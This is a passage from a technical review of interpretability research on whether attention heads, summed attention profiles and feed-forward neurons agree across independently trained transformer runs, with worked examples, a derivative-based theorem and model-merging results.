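A head's previous-token score is the share of its attention that goes to the previous token, so a score of 0.8 means 80%. The score can be interpreted without matching heads between runs. Trott measured it for nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints, using sentences from a corpus of English stories.

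Previous-token heads appeared in all the models at about the same time. Each model's highest previous-token score began to climb around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Between seeds of the same size, the curves of this score over training had an average correlation of 0.99. This is only slightly higher than the 0.95 correlation between models of different sizes, and any two curves that start low, rise steeply around step 1,000 and then level off will correlate strongly. In the larger models, the score rose a little earlier and more steeply, and reached a slightly higher peak.

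The position of the heads was less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, Trott found only limited agreement in position. The findings on position also changed when heads were measured by their attention to the previous token divided by their attention to the current one, while the findings on timing stayed essentially the same.

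Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found much the same using ambiguous nouns such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how much each head attends from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. In the standard 14-million-parameter Pythia, one head in layer 3 gives that word 76% of its attention on average.

They then repeated the analysis on the nine other seeds, using all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, the largest change in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott suggest that the same ability may depend on different mechanisms even in models with the same design. They say the seeds all trained on the same sequence of tokens, but the Pythia seeds also differ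 in data order, so the initial weights may not be the only reason the layer varies.

The two studies are not independent. They use the same nine models, and a plain previous-token head would also do very well on the test with ambiguous words, because the clarifying word always comes immediately before the noun. When Rivière and Trott moved the clarifying word further away or changed its part of speech, the heads in the smallest model performed poorly. So the layer 3 or 4 split probably shows up twice because both studies picked out largely the same heads.

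A shift of one layer is also a mild form of disagreement. Both kinds of seed have a head that performs the same function in the middle of the model, and it forms at about the same point in training. But Bali and colleagues match heads only within the same layer, so their method could give such a head a low score when its real match is one layer up. This can't explain much of the dip in their own models, where allowing matches from any layer helped only slightly. It does show that seeds can share a type of head that still gets a low stability score.

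### Whether heads are identifiable across models

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) report that attention summed over all heads agrees well between models. But they call individual heads "generally not empirically identifiable across models", citing two 2026 papers in support. Neither of those papers compares heads from different seeds.

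One of the two is Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into simpler parts. Going by its title, the paper is about whether this tool gives repeatable results, not whether two language models have the same attention heads.

The other is Xu's paper, which is about heads but compares three models from different sources: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. These differ in design or training data, usually both, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the random seed.

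Xu finds heads with a given attention pattern, switches them off as a group by replacing their outputs with an average, and measures how much worse the model does on a task. As a control, Xu does the same ten times with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. One task asks the model to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is Anna. Switching off the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised OLMo's by 6. OLMo depended more on heads that attend to the repeated name (a 32-point drop), and OLMoE on heads that attend to the correct name (an 18-point drop).

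Xu slightly overstates the differences in concluding that, across four tasks and three models, no two of the twelve combinations rely on the same type of head to a similar degree. On a task of remembering who lives in which city, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points respectively.

A head can have the expected attention pattern without the expected role. Pythia has heads that attend to the correct name, but switching them off improved its accuracy by 7 points. Comparing attention patterns between seeds would not reveal such a difference in role, even if the patterns matched perfectly.

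A related paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), does compare seeds, using six from one small model. For each seed, it picks out the heads whose outputs stand out on a measure of how many independent directions they use. For the same task, each seed gave a different set. All four heads were in the first layer in seed 42, but in the seventh and eighth layers, the last two listed, in seed 271. Some seeds share a few head numbers, but the numbering is arbitrary, so the overlap means little.

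The paper also tested whether the head positions chosen in one seed matter in another. Removing seed 271's own four heads lowered its task score from 0.526 to 0.273, and removing the heads at the four positions chosen in seed 42 lowered it to 0.251. These similar drops don't establish that the two seeds share a mechanism. Removing random heads had almost no effect, but those heads came from the seventh and eighth layers, and first-layer heads can be important for nearly everything. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that removing five random first-layer heads lowered the score on a sequence-continuation task by an average of 57.5 points. A control with random first-layer heads would be needed to tell whether the positions chosen in seed 42 matter more in seed 271 than random ones.

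*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) lists the heads that specialise in each training run of transformers that generate video. Two runs with 760 million parameters had five of these head positions in common, where random selection would give 0.82. All five were in the first layer, however, and within that layer the overlap was no greater than chance. Heads in the first layer specialised in both runs, but there is no evidence that training assigns the same roles to the same heads within it.

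## Comparing attention added up over all heads

Adding up attention over all heads avoids having to match individual heads between runs. The total that each token receives doesn't depend on the order of the heads, or on whether a function performed by one head in one run is split between two in another. Maiorca and colleagues compared such totals across 67 language models and found close agreement, even though individual heads match poorly between seeds.

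### How marginal attention works

They call their measure marginal attention. For each head, it takes the attention that a token receives, averages it over the positions that attend, and weights it by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, the marginal attention of head $h$ to token $j$ is

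$$m^{(h)}_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W^{(h)}_O W^{(h)}_V x_j\rVert\,A^{(h)}_{ij}.$$

The weight is there because a head can attend strongly to a token and still write very little from it.

Here is an example with three tokens and two heads. Each cell lists the values for tokens 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from position 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Attention from position 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
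| Attention from position 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 |
| Average over positions | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Length of what the head writes | 0.5, 2, 2 | 1, 1.5, 1 |
| Marginal attention | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 |

Adding the attention over the two heads gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for the three tokens. Dividing these by their total of 2.0 gives a per-token profile of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Adding over the tokens instead gives 0.8 for head 1 and 1.2 for head 2, so the per-head profile is 0.40 and 0.60.

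Both profiles discard a lot of information. If position 2 of head 1 split its attention 0.9 to 0.1, and position 3 split it 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, neither profile would change. The per-token profile also doesn't show which head attends to which token. The per-head profile mainly measures how much each head writes. Without the length weight, every head would have the same share, because each head's attention adds up to one at every position.

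### Agreement between models on the same text

The 67 models come from 38 families and have between 0.27 billion and 117 billion parameters. Maiorca and colleagues ran them on 850 documents, 50 from each of 17 parts of the Pile, using at most 2,048 tokens of each. Because the models' tokenizers split text differently, the researchers assigned each token's value to all the characters it covers.

Maiorca and colleagues also had to remove the effect of position. Token 3 in the example can receive attention only from position 3, while token 1 can receive it from all three, so the profiles of any two GPT-style models will both be higher for early tokens. They converted each profile to ranks, divided the document into 50 stretches and subtracted each stretch's average rank from the ranks within it. Then they computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two profiles put the characters in the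 same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Using ranks also prevents the first token of a text from dominating the score as it can with a cosine, because it can only rank first, however much attention it attracts.

On average, a model's per-token profile had a correlation of 0.87 with the average profile of the other 66 models. The correlation with their average profile for a different document was only 0.02, which shows that the agreement is specific to the text. The head stability scores lack a baseline of this kind. Deleting punctuation and spaces raised the agreement very slightly, so it doesn't come from the models all attending to full stops and commas.

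The mean correlation between pairs of the 67 models was 0.76. The figure of 0.87 is higher because averaging many models removes their individual differences. The correlation was 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.89 between two sizes from the same family, and 0.76 between models from different labs with different data and tokenizers.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, had already found something similar without averaging over positions. They averaged each model's whole attention pattern for a text over heads and layers, then treated the result as an image. They took one model's image and searched another model's images for the closest one. Among three GPT-style models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the closest image came from the same text 83% to 96% of the time. This search is a weaker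 test than a correlation, because the image from the right text only has to be closer than the others. The similarity disappeared when they perturbed the models' weights.

Per-head profiles agreed much less. Heads in different models don't correspond to one another, so Maiorca and colleagues averaged each model's per-head profile over 170 documents and grouped the heads into ten bins by relative depth. The correlation over these bins was 0.37 between architectures, 0.82 between families that share an architecture, and 0.99 between two halves of the documents within one model.

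The 0.37 shows only that different architectures distribute their writing differently over depth, and is not evidence that the models have different heads. The figures are approximate because the stored data gave every head in a layer that layer's average value size. Maiorca and colleagues report no per-head comparison between seeds.

### Agreement between seeds and on scrambled text

They report per-token agreement for the Pythia seeds. At each size, they compared each of the ten runs with the average of the other nine.

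| Model size | Agreement with the other nine seeds |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.78 |
| 31 million | 0.87 |
| 70 million | 0.91 |
| 160 million | 0.95 |
| 410 million | 0.94 |

The slight drop at 410 million parameters may come from seeds 3 and 4, the two runs with loss spikes. At that size, the mean correlation between two individual seeds was 0.90.

The 14-million-parameter runs share a design, a tokenizer and a corpus, yet they agree with each other less than the 67 assorted models agree with their consensus. So a shared design does not guarantee high agreement. One possible reason is that models come to agree by learning to predict text, and small models predict it less well. But larger models also have more heads, and averaging over more heads reduces noise, which alone could make agreement rise with size.

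A run of the 410-million-parameter Pythia supports the idea that learning to predict text matters. Maiorca and colleagues compared its profile at 28 checkpoints with the average of four finished models from other families. Agreement was near zero until the model predicted text better than a table of token-pair frequencies would. Agreement then rose quickly, with most of the increase by step 8,000, and ended at 0.84. They followed only one run, on 60 short passages.

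Scrambling the text lowers the agreement. Among the Pythia models, it was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 with the words in random order and 0.60 on random tokens. The last two figures are less certain than the first, because 2,048 scrambled tokens cover fewer characters. Even so, 0.60 is high for text with no meaning, so some of the agreement must come from how the models react to individual tokens, such as by attending more to rare ones, rather than from how the words fit together.

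To find out what the shared profile contains, Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the consensus from each word's position, spelling and punctuation, frequency, predictability and grammatical role. Grammatical role was the best single predictor. Together, these properties reached a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.88 for a typical model, so much of the shared profile remains unexplained.

### Why similar predictions imply similar derivatives

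Maiorca and colleagues explain the agreement with a theorem about derivatives. At each position, a model produces a list of logits, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities. The input-output Jacobian contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the tokens' embeddings, which are their starting vectors. Write $J_{ij}$ for the part that describes how the logits at position $i$ respond to the embedding of token $j$. The marginal influence of token $j$ is the total size of these responses, as a share of the total for all tokens:

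$$g_j=\frac{\sum_{i\ge j}\lVert J_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{k}\sum_{i\ge k}\lVert J_{ik}\rVert}.$$

The theorem says that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same logits must have nearly the same marginal influence. The main part of the proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the two models' logits differ by at most $\delta$ on a text, and also on every version of it in which one embedding has moved by less than a distance $R$.
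2. Suppose each model is smooth, so that moving an embedding by $r$ changes the derivatives by at most $Mr$. If one uses the original derivatives to predict how the logits will change, the error is then at most $Mr^2/2$.
3. The logits of the two models agree to within $\delta$ both before and after the move, so the changes in them differ by at most $2\delta$. Adding the prediction errors of both models and dividing by $r$ shows that the derivatives in the direction of the move differ by at most $2\delta/r+Mr$.
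4. This is true for every $r$ below $R$, so one can choose the $r$ that gives the tightest bound. That is $r=\sqrt{2\delta/M}$, if it is small enough, and the bound is then $2\sqrt{2M\delta}$.

With $M=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, for example, the best step is 0.1 and the derivatives differ by at most 0.4. Halving that bound requires cutting the logit gap to a quarter of its size.

Smoothness is essential here. The functions $0$ and $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the second has slopes as steep as 10.

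Two more assumptions extend the result from single derivatives to the whole profile. Each prediction must depend at least a little on the token at its own position, which keeps the total in the denominator from approaching zero. The dependence on earlier tokens must also fade with distance. The summed difference between the two profiles is then at most $\epsilon$, which doesn't depend on text length and goes to zero as $\delta$ and $M$ do.

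The condition on the logits is stricter than requiring similar predictions. Suppose one model gives three words the probabilities 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is below 0.002. But the third word's logit, measured relative to the first word's, differs by 2.3 between the two models.

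Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this gap matters for a related question. They construct two models whose final representations are not linear maps of each other, then make both models increasingly certain of the same answers. The KL divergence between the models goes to zero, but their representations stay just as different. This doesn't contradict the theorem on derivatives, because the logits of the unlikely answers remain far apart. But training mainly rewards a model for giving the right token a high probability, so it doesn't guarantee the small logit differences that the theorem needs. Training also doesn't test a model on slightly shifted embeddings, which correspond to no real token.

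The theorem's bound may also be too loose to be useful for real models. Maiorca and colleagues measured rough indicators of their assumptions but did not calculate $\epsilon$. Two profiles can differ by at most 2, so a bound above that is uninformative. They found that dependence on earlier tokens fades slowly, with a fifth to a third of it on tokens more than 512 positions back. The proof handles nearby and distant tokens separately. If the cutoff is 512 tokens and a fifth of the dependence lies beyond it, their formula gives at least 0.8 even for two models with identical logits. A more distant cutoff helps only if the derivatives agree very closely, because the bound multiplies their difference by the distance.

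The predicted trend appears in the data. Across 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, pairs with a larger logit gap tended to agree less on marginal influence (Spearman correlation −0.88). However, the pairs aren't independent, since the 15 Pythia pairs come from only six models. For marginal attention, the trend held only within each group of models with the same tokenizer.

### Where the argument is heuristic

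The theorem does not mention attention. Maiorca and colleagues connect it to marginal attention with a measurement and an informal argument. They compared the two profiles in one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 85 documents and found a correlation of 0.635, compared with 0.02 when the profiles came from different documents.

The informal argument starts with a single attention layer and treats its attention pattern as fixed. Head $h$ adds $A_{ij}W_OW_Vx_j$ to position $i$, and the derivative of this term with respect to $x_j$ is $A_{ij}W_OW_V$. Multiplying this derivative by $x_j$ gives a vector of length $A_{ij}\lVert W_OW_Vx_j\rVert$, the quantity that marginal attention sums.

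Getting from there to the real Jacobian takes several approximations. Marginal attention adds the lengths of the heads' contributions, whereas the Jacobian adds the contributions themselves, which could cancel. Maiorca and colleagues found little cancellation. In four finished models, the combined size was at most 17% below what it would be if the heads wrote in unrelated directions. Marginal attention also covers only the direction of $x_j$, while marginal influence covers all directions.

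The argument is weakest when it extends to many layers. Information can pass from one token to a second and then to a third, and the argument assumes that these indirect routes spread evenly enough not to alter the profile. Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge that such an even spread is impossible in GPT-style models, where more positions always attend to early tokens than to later ones. Their final sum also leaves out the feed-forward sub-layers.

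Even if the 0.635 correlation is accurate, the theorem can't fully account for the agreement. Suppose two models had identical marginal influence, and each model's attention profile correlated with it at 0.635. If the remaining variation were independent in the two models, their attention profiles would correlate at about $0.635^2=0.40$, but the actual average is 0.76. Noise in the estimated derivatives could explain part of the difference, but the models probably also share something about attention that marginal influence doesn't capture. A comparison of 16 models also suggests this, since their agreement with the consensus was 0.86 for attention and only 0.77 for an approximate version of influence.

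Maiorca and colleagues calculated marginal influence for four Mamba models, which pass information along the text through a running state instead of attention heads. On 100 documents, the Mamba models' marginal influence correlated with the attention consensus at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Models can thus depend on much the same tokens through entirely different mechanisms, so agreement between two transformers on this measure doesn't show that they work the same way inside.

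### How far seeds agree in their outputs

The theorem would be of little use for comparing seeds if their predictions were very different. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this by averaging the KL divergence between pairs of Pythia seeds over 4,662 tokens of text. They found four phases in training:

- Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so the seeds agree simply because they have learned nothing.
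- From step 16 to 256, the seeds become much more alike as they all learn how common each token is. They still ignore the context.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they drift apart as each begins to use context in its own way.
- After step 2,000, the larger models slowly reconverge, but the smallest don't.

The last phase began at about the time the models became better at using earlier context. Researchers associate this improvement with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help to stabilise training, but the evidence is only that the two happen together.

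Van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement on multiple-choice answers fell from a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000 to a final value of about 0.5. The full distributions were already moving apart around step 1,000.

The average also hides large differences between tokens. Models trained from different seeds agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues found similar phases on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the MultiBERTs, they found the last two phases, but the public checkpoints start too late to show the earlier ones. They used only English text and caution that the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training may have shaped the early phases.

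Output agreement and per-token attention agreement both increase with model size, as one would expect from the theorem. But no one has yet shown that the Pythia seeds with the closest predictions also have the closest attention profiles.

### Whether the agreement extends to the middle layers

Neither study gives its result by layer. Fehlauer and colleagues looked only at final outputs. The per-token profile of Maiorca and colleagues adds up the heads of every layer, so the pooled figure of 0.87 does not measure the middle layers separately. Their per-head profiles distinguish ten levels of depth, but they record how much the heads at each level write, not which tokens those heads attend to.

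Strong disagreement in the middle layers could easily go unnoticed in the total, because layers that write longer vectors count for more. The middle third might contribute only a tenth of the variation in the profile, independently of the rest. If it then disagreed completely between two runs while the other layers agreed perfectly, the two profiles would still have a correlation of about 0.90, the same as for two seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia.

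Liang and colleagues pooled the layers because models with different numbers of layers are hard to compare layer by layer. Seeds of one model all have the same number of layers, so one could calculate the per-token profile separately for each layer of the Pythia seeds, whose checkpoints are public, and see whether agreement falls in the middle layers.

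## Comparing feed-forward neurons and activations

Al-Zuraiqi also claims that feed-forward activations agree even more closely between training runs than attention patterns do. Measurements of individual neurons don't support this. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that researchers have checked, roughly 95% to 99% of neurons lack a close counterpart in models trained with other seeds. However, agreement depends heavily on what researchers compare and how much freedom they allow in matching it.

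### How the unit and the map change the score

Suppose two training runs, A and B, each produce a model with three neurons in a feed-forward layer. We give both models the same text, record every neuron's activation at every token, and compute the Pearson correlation between each neuron in A and each neuron in B. The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

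| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Neurons with the same number have an average correlation of 0.37, which means little because the numbering is arbitrary. Matching each neuron in A to its most correlated neuron in B raises the average to 0.63, but matches both A1 and A2 to B2. If each neuron can be used only once, the best pairing is A1 with B3, A2 with B2 and A3 with B1, for an average of 0.60. This pairing excludes the highest correlation in the table, between A1 and B2, because using it would leave A2 with a correlation of at most 0.2.

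*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares independently trained language and vision transformers. It keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. In the example, A1 pairs with B2 and A3 with B1, while A2 has no partner.

One can also predict each neuron of A from a weighted sum of all the neurons of B. How well this works depends on how B's neurons correlate with each other. If B1 and B2 correlate at 0.1, B1 and B3 at 0.2, and B2 and B3 at 0.4, the best weighted sums correlate with A's neurons at 0.90, 0.75 and 0.46, an average of 0.70. In a real layer with thousands of neurons, a weighted sum can outperform the best single neuron by far more. If a neuron in one run equals the sum of ten uncorrelated, equally variable neurons in the other, it correlates at only 0.32 with each of them, but a weighted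 sum reproduces it perfectly.

Rotations are more flexible than one-to-one pairings of neurons but less flexible than general linear maps. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be uncorrelated neurons in B with equal variance, and suppose that A's neurons compute $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(b_2-b_1)/\sqrt2$. The best pairing gives a correlation of 0.71, while a rotation by 45 degrees gives an exact match. If A's neurons compute $b_1$ and $b_1+b_2$ instead, no rotation fits exactly, but a linear map does.

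Rotating a model's neurons changes what it computes, so one-to-one matching tests whether two runs have learned the same individual neurons, while a linear map tests whether their layers contain the same information. CKA also compares whole layers, and because it is unaffected by rotation, it can't show whether any individual neurons correspond.

A third option is to compare the vectors that the sub-layer adds to the residual stream. Neurons that contribute more to these vectors count for more in the comparison, and the vectors can match even when the neurons don't. For example, one run may have a single neuron where the other has two copies, each with half the output weight. But this comparison also needs a map between the two residual streams.

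The choice between correlation and cosine similarity also matters, because cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean first. If two neurons vary independently and each has a mean three times its standard deviation, their correlation is 0 but their cosine similarity is 0.90. Feed-forward activations could therefore have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with nothing in common except a constant offset.

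### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across the five Stanford seeds of GPT-2 small, did the same for GPT-2 medium, and ran a further comparison on Pythia-160M. They took one seed as the reference and correlated each of its neurons with every neuron in every layer of the other four, over 100 million tokens from the Pile. For each reference neuron, they kept the highest correlation in each of those four seeds.

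With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be fairly high by luck. To correct for this, they repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which is roughly a random rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other seeds:

$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\left(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right).$$

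Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a neuron of seed $m$ and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and the mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, and they acknowledge that they have no principled reason for this threshold.

This correction shows only that individual neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same layer, so neurons are meaningful units to some extent.

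By this standard, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 1.23% in GPT-2 medium (although the published count for GPT-2 medium works out at 1.27%). The threshold applies to the average over the other seeds, so a neuron can count as universal without having a counterpart in every seed. But the seeds differ little. For a universal neuron in GPT-2 medium, the best match scored on average only 0.105 higher in the most favourable seed than in the least favourable one.

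Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may be more common in GPT-2 small because they become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The two models differ in training text, position encoding and dropout, among other things.

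Duplicate neurons may also contribute. GPT-2 small has more neurons with nearly the same weights as another of its neurons, and several neurons in one run can be matched to the same neuron in another. If one run has five near-copies of a neuron and another run has one, all five can count as universal.

Universal neurons are inactive most of the time but occasionally respond very strongly, and many have an obvious interpretation. The values of a typical non-universal neuron before $\sigma$ instead follow something close to a bell curve. A correlation test favours neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, and it can miss computations spread over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues take the low shares as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does.

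Although the search covered all layers, a neuron's best match in the other seed tended to be at a similar depth. Many of the universal neurons also belong to families that appear at particular depths. GPT-2 medium, the main model in the study, has 24 layers, numbered here from 0.

| Family | What the neurons do | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to one word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
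| Position | Respond to a token's position in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous-token | Respond to the token before the current one | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | Respond to negation, plurals, verb forms and so on | No particular part of the model |
| Prediction | Make a related set of tokens more likely | Increasingly common after the halfway point |
| Suppression | Make a related set of tokens less likely | Mostly the very end |

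No family is concentrated in the middle third (layers 8 to 15), although prediction neurons start to become common there. This could partly be because the researchers identified families by running automated tests for easily labeled properties. They also found many neurons that respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Canada, but these were harder to test for.

The neurons' weights revealed the last two families, prediction neurons and suppression neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the final predictions shows which tokens it makes more or less likely. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons grew more common in the second half of the network until suppression neurons outnumbered them at the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. As with previous-token heads, runs can have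 the same kinds of neurons at roughly the same depths, even if most individual neurons have no close match in other runs.

### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five GPT-2 small runs through training with nearly the same method. They used 5 million tokens and applied the threshold to each pair of seeds separately. The table gives the average percentage of universal neurons at three points in the 400,000-step runs.

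| Point in training | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 steps | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 steps | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At 300,000 steps, the share is almost five times as large with the loosest threshold as with the strictest, so any single percentage depends partly on the chosen threshold. The 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same design, but the two figures come from different checkpoints, amounts of text and ways of combining seeds.

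Nandan and colleagues describe universal neurons as appearing early and increasing steadily. But with the threshold at 0.5, the share of universal neurons at the first checkpoint is already 83% of the share at the last, and most of the remaining growth comes before step 200,000. The neurons must have become similar mainly in the first quarter of training, which the study doesn't cover.

Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. This persistence was above 90% in the last two layers (10 and 11, counting from 0) and lowest in layers 2 to 5, which only partly overlap with the middle third of the model (layers 4 to 7). Persistence is also a poor measure of similarity, because a neuron just above the threshold can lose its universal status after a tiny change. A layer with many borderline neurons will therefore have low persistence even if its neurons barely change.

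The study also switched off groups of neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing all the universal neurons, especially those in the first layer, changed the predictions a lot. That would fit with the first layer having many unigram neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues say add to the information in the token's starting vector.

The result for the control group is hard to believe, however. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the neurons in the model, had a minimal effect. This would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs its feed-forward sub-layers apart from a few thousand neurons. The experiment may contain an error, or the control group may have been much smaller than the description suggests. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that the shared neurons account for most of what the feed-forward sub-layers contribute.

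### Feed-forward and attention features on one scale

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, come closest to comparing the two sub-layers directly. They ran five of the MultiBERTs, which form ten pairs, on about 100,000 sentences from books. For each feed-forward sub-layer, they found the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total correlation, as in the small example above.

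They matched attention heads similarly, but in two stages, using the values each head has gathered from other tokens just before the output matrix $W_O$. First they found the best pairing of these values for every pair of heads. Then they used the total for each pair to match the heads.

Matching raised the average correlations for both feed-forward and attention features, but neither average exceeded 0.3 in any layer, far below 0.85. This is roughly what one would expect from the GPT-2 results, where a few neurons match well and the rest poorly, although BERT is a different kind of model.

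The comparison isn't quite fair to attention. Pairing units one by one suits feed-forward neurons, because their coordinates are fixed apart from their order. The values inside a head have no fixed coordinates, so two heads could do exactly the same thing and still score poorly. Feed-forward neurons also have more candidates to pair with, 3,072 in each layer compared with 64 values in each head. Both differences favour the feed-forward side, so a higher feed-forward correlation would not establish that feed-forward sub-layers agree more.

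These scores also don't measure attention patterns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* covers both kinds of sub-layer too, but it only tests whether a score can identify the corresponding layer in another run. A layer can pass that test without being very similar to its counterpart.

A fairer comparison would use the vectors that each sub-layer adds to the residual stream. One could fit a linear map from one seed's attention output to another's on half of the text, measure how much of the variation it predicts on the other half, and do the same for the feed-forward output of the same block. This would score both sub-layers on the same scale at every depth, regardless of how either arranges its internal values. Repeating the test with mismatched texts would show how much of the score comes from chance.

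Even then, the two results wouldn't be independent. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the first token, which reduces the size of the head's output. A difference in one feed-forward neuron can therefore cause a difference in attention one layer later.

### Merging two models after matching their neurons

Another way to test a matching is to average the weights of two models and see whether the merged model still works. The two small networks from the first part of this reference have the same two neurons in opposite orders. If we average their weights without reordering the neurons, both neurons become $\sigma(x_1+0.5x_2-0.5)$, each with an output weight of 1.5. For the input (2, 1), the merged network gives 6 instead of 1. If we first swap the neurons of network B, the average is identical to network A.

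The usual measure is the loss barrier. It is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights, minus the average loss of the two original models:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

For Verma and Elbayad's ten pairs of BERT models, matching both feed-forward neurons and attention heads reduced the perplexity of the model halfway between each pair almost sevenfold compared with averaging without matching. They also kept the feed-forward neurons matched and varied the treatment of attention to see how much it mattered.

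| Treatment of attention | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| No matching | 4.31 |
| Matching values within heads of the same number | 4.13 |
| Matching values regardless of which head they belong to | 3.97 |
| Matching heads, then values within them | 3.71 |

Even the lowest of these barriers is large. If the loss is in natural-logarithm units, as is usual, that barrier means a perplexity about 40 times that of the original models. After the models were fine-tuned for eight language tasks, matching lowered the barrier on six and raised it on two.

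This result may not mean that the two models' neurons are mostly different, because the merged model also averages everything that reads from or writes to the residual stream. When Verma and Elbayad reordered the residual stream's coordinates too, barriers on the original language task were above 7, compared with 4.95 without that reordering. Pairing coordinates may be the wrong kind of map for the stream, in which case poor alignment between the streams could keep the barrier high even if the neurons were well matched.

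Theus and colleagues, in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use a different kind of map for each part of the model. The rule is that changing a component's coordinates must leave the model's function intact:

- Feed-forward neurons with GELU, the smooth version of $\sigma$ in GPT-2 and BERT, allow only reordering.
- With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, one can also split a neuron into weighted shares.
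- Attention heads allow both reordering and splitting.
- The residual stream allows any rotation, once one has absorbed some of the normalisation step into the neighbouring weights.

GELU is stricter than ReLU because splitting a positive input into smaller ones can change the total output. Under ReLU, an input of 2 gives the same total as two inputs of 1. Under GELU, an input of 2 gives 1.95, but two inputs of 1 give 0.84 each, or 1.68 in total.

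They found the maps in three ways. Activation matching is Verma and Elbayad's method. Weight matching pairs neurons and heads with similar weights and fits a single rotation for the whole residual stream. Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution, merges the models in roughly equal proportions, measures the merged model's loss on training data, and adjusts the pairings and the rotation to reduce it. The table gives the barriers for small vision transformers, trained on two collections of tiny photographs, and for a six-layer version of GPT-2.

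| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
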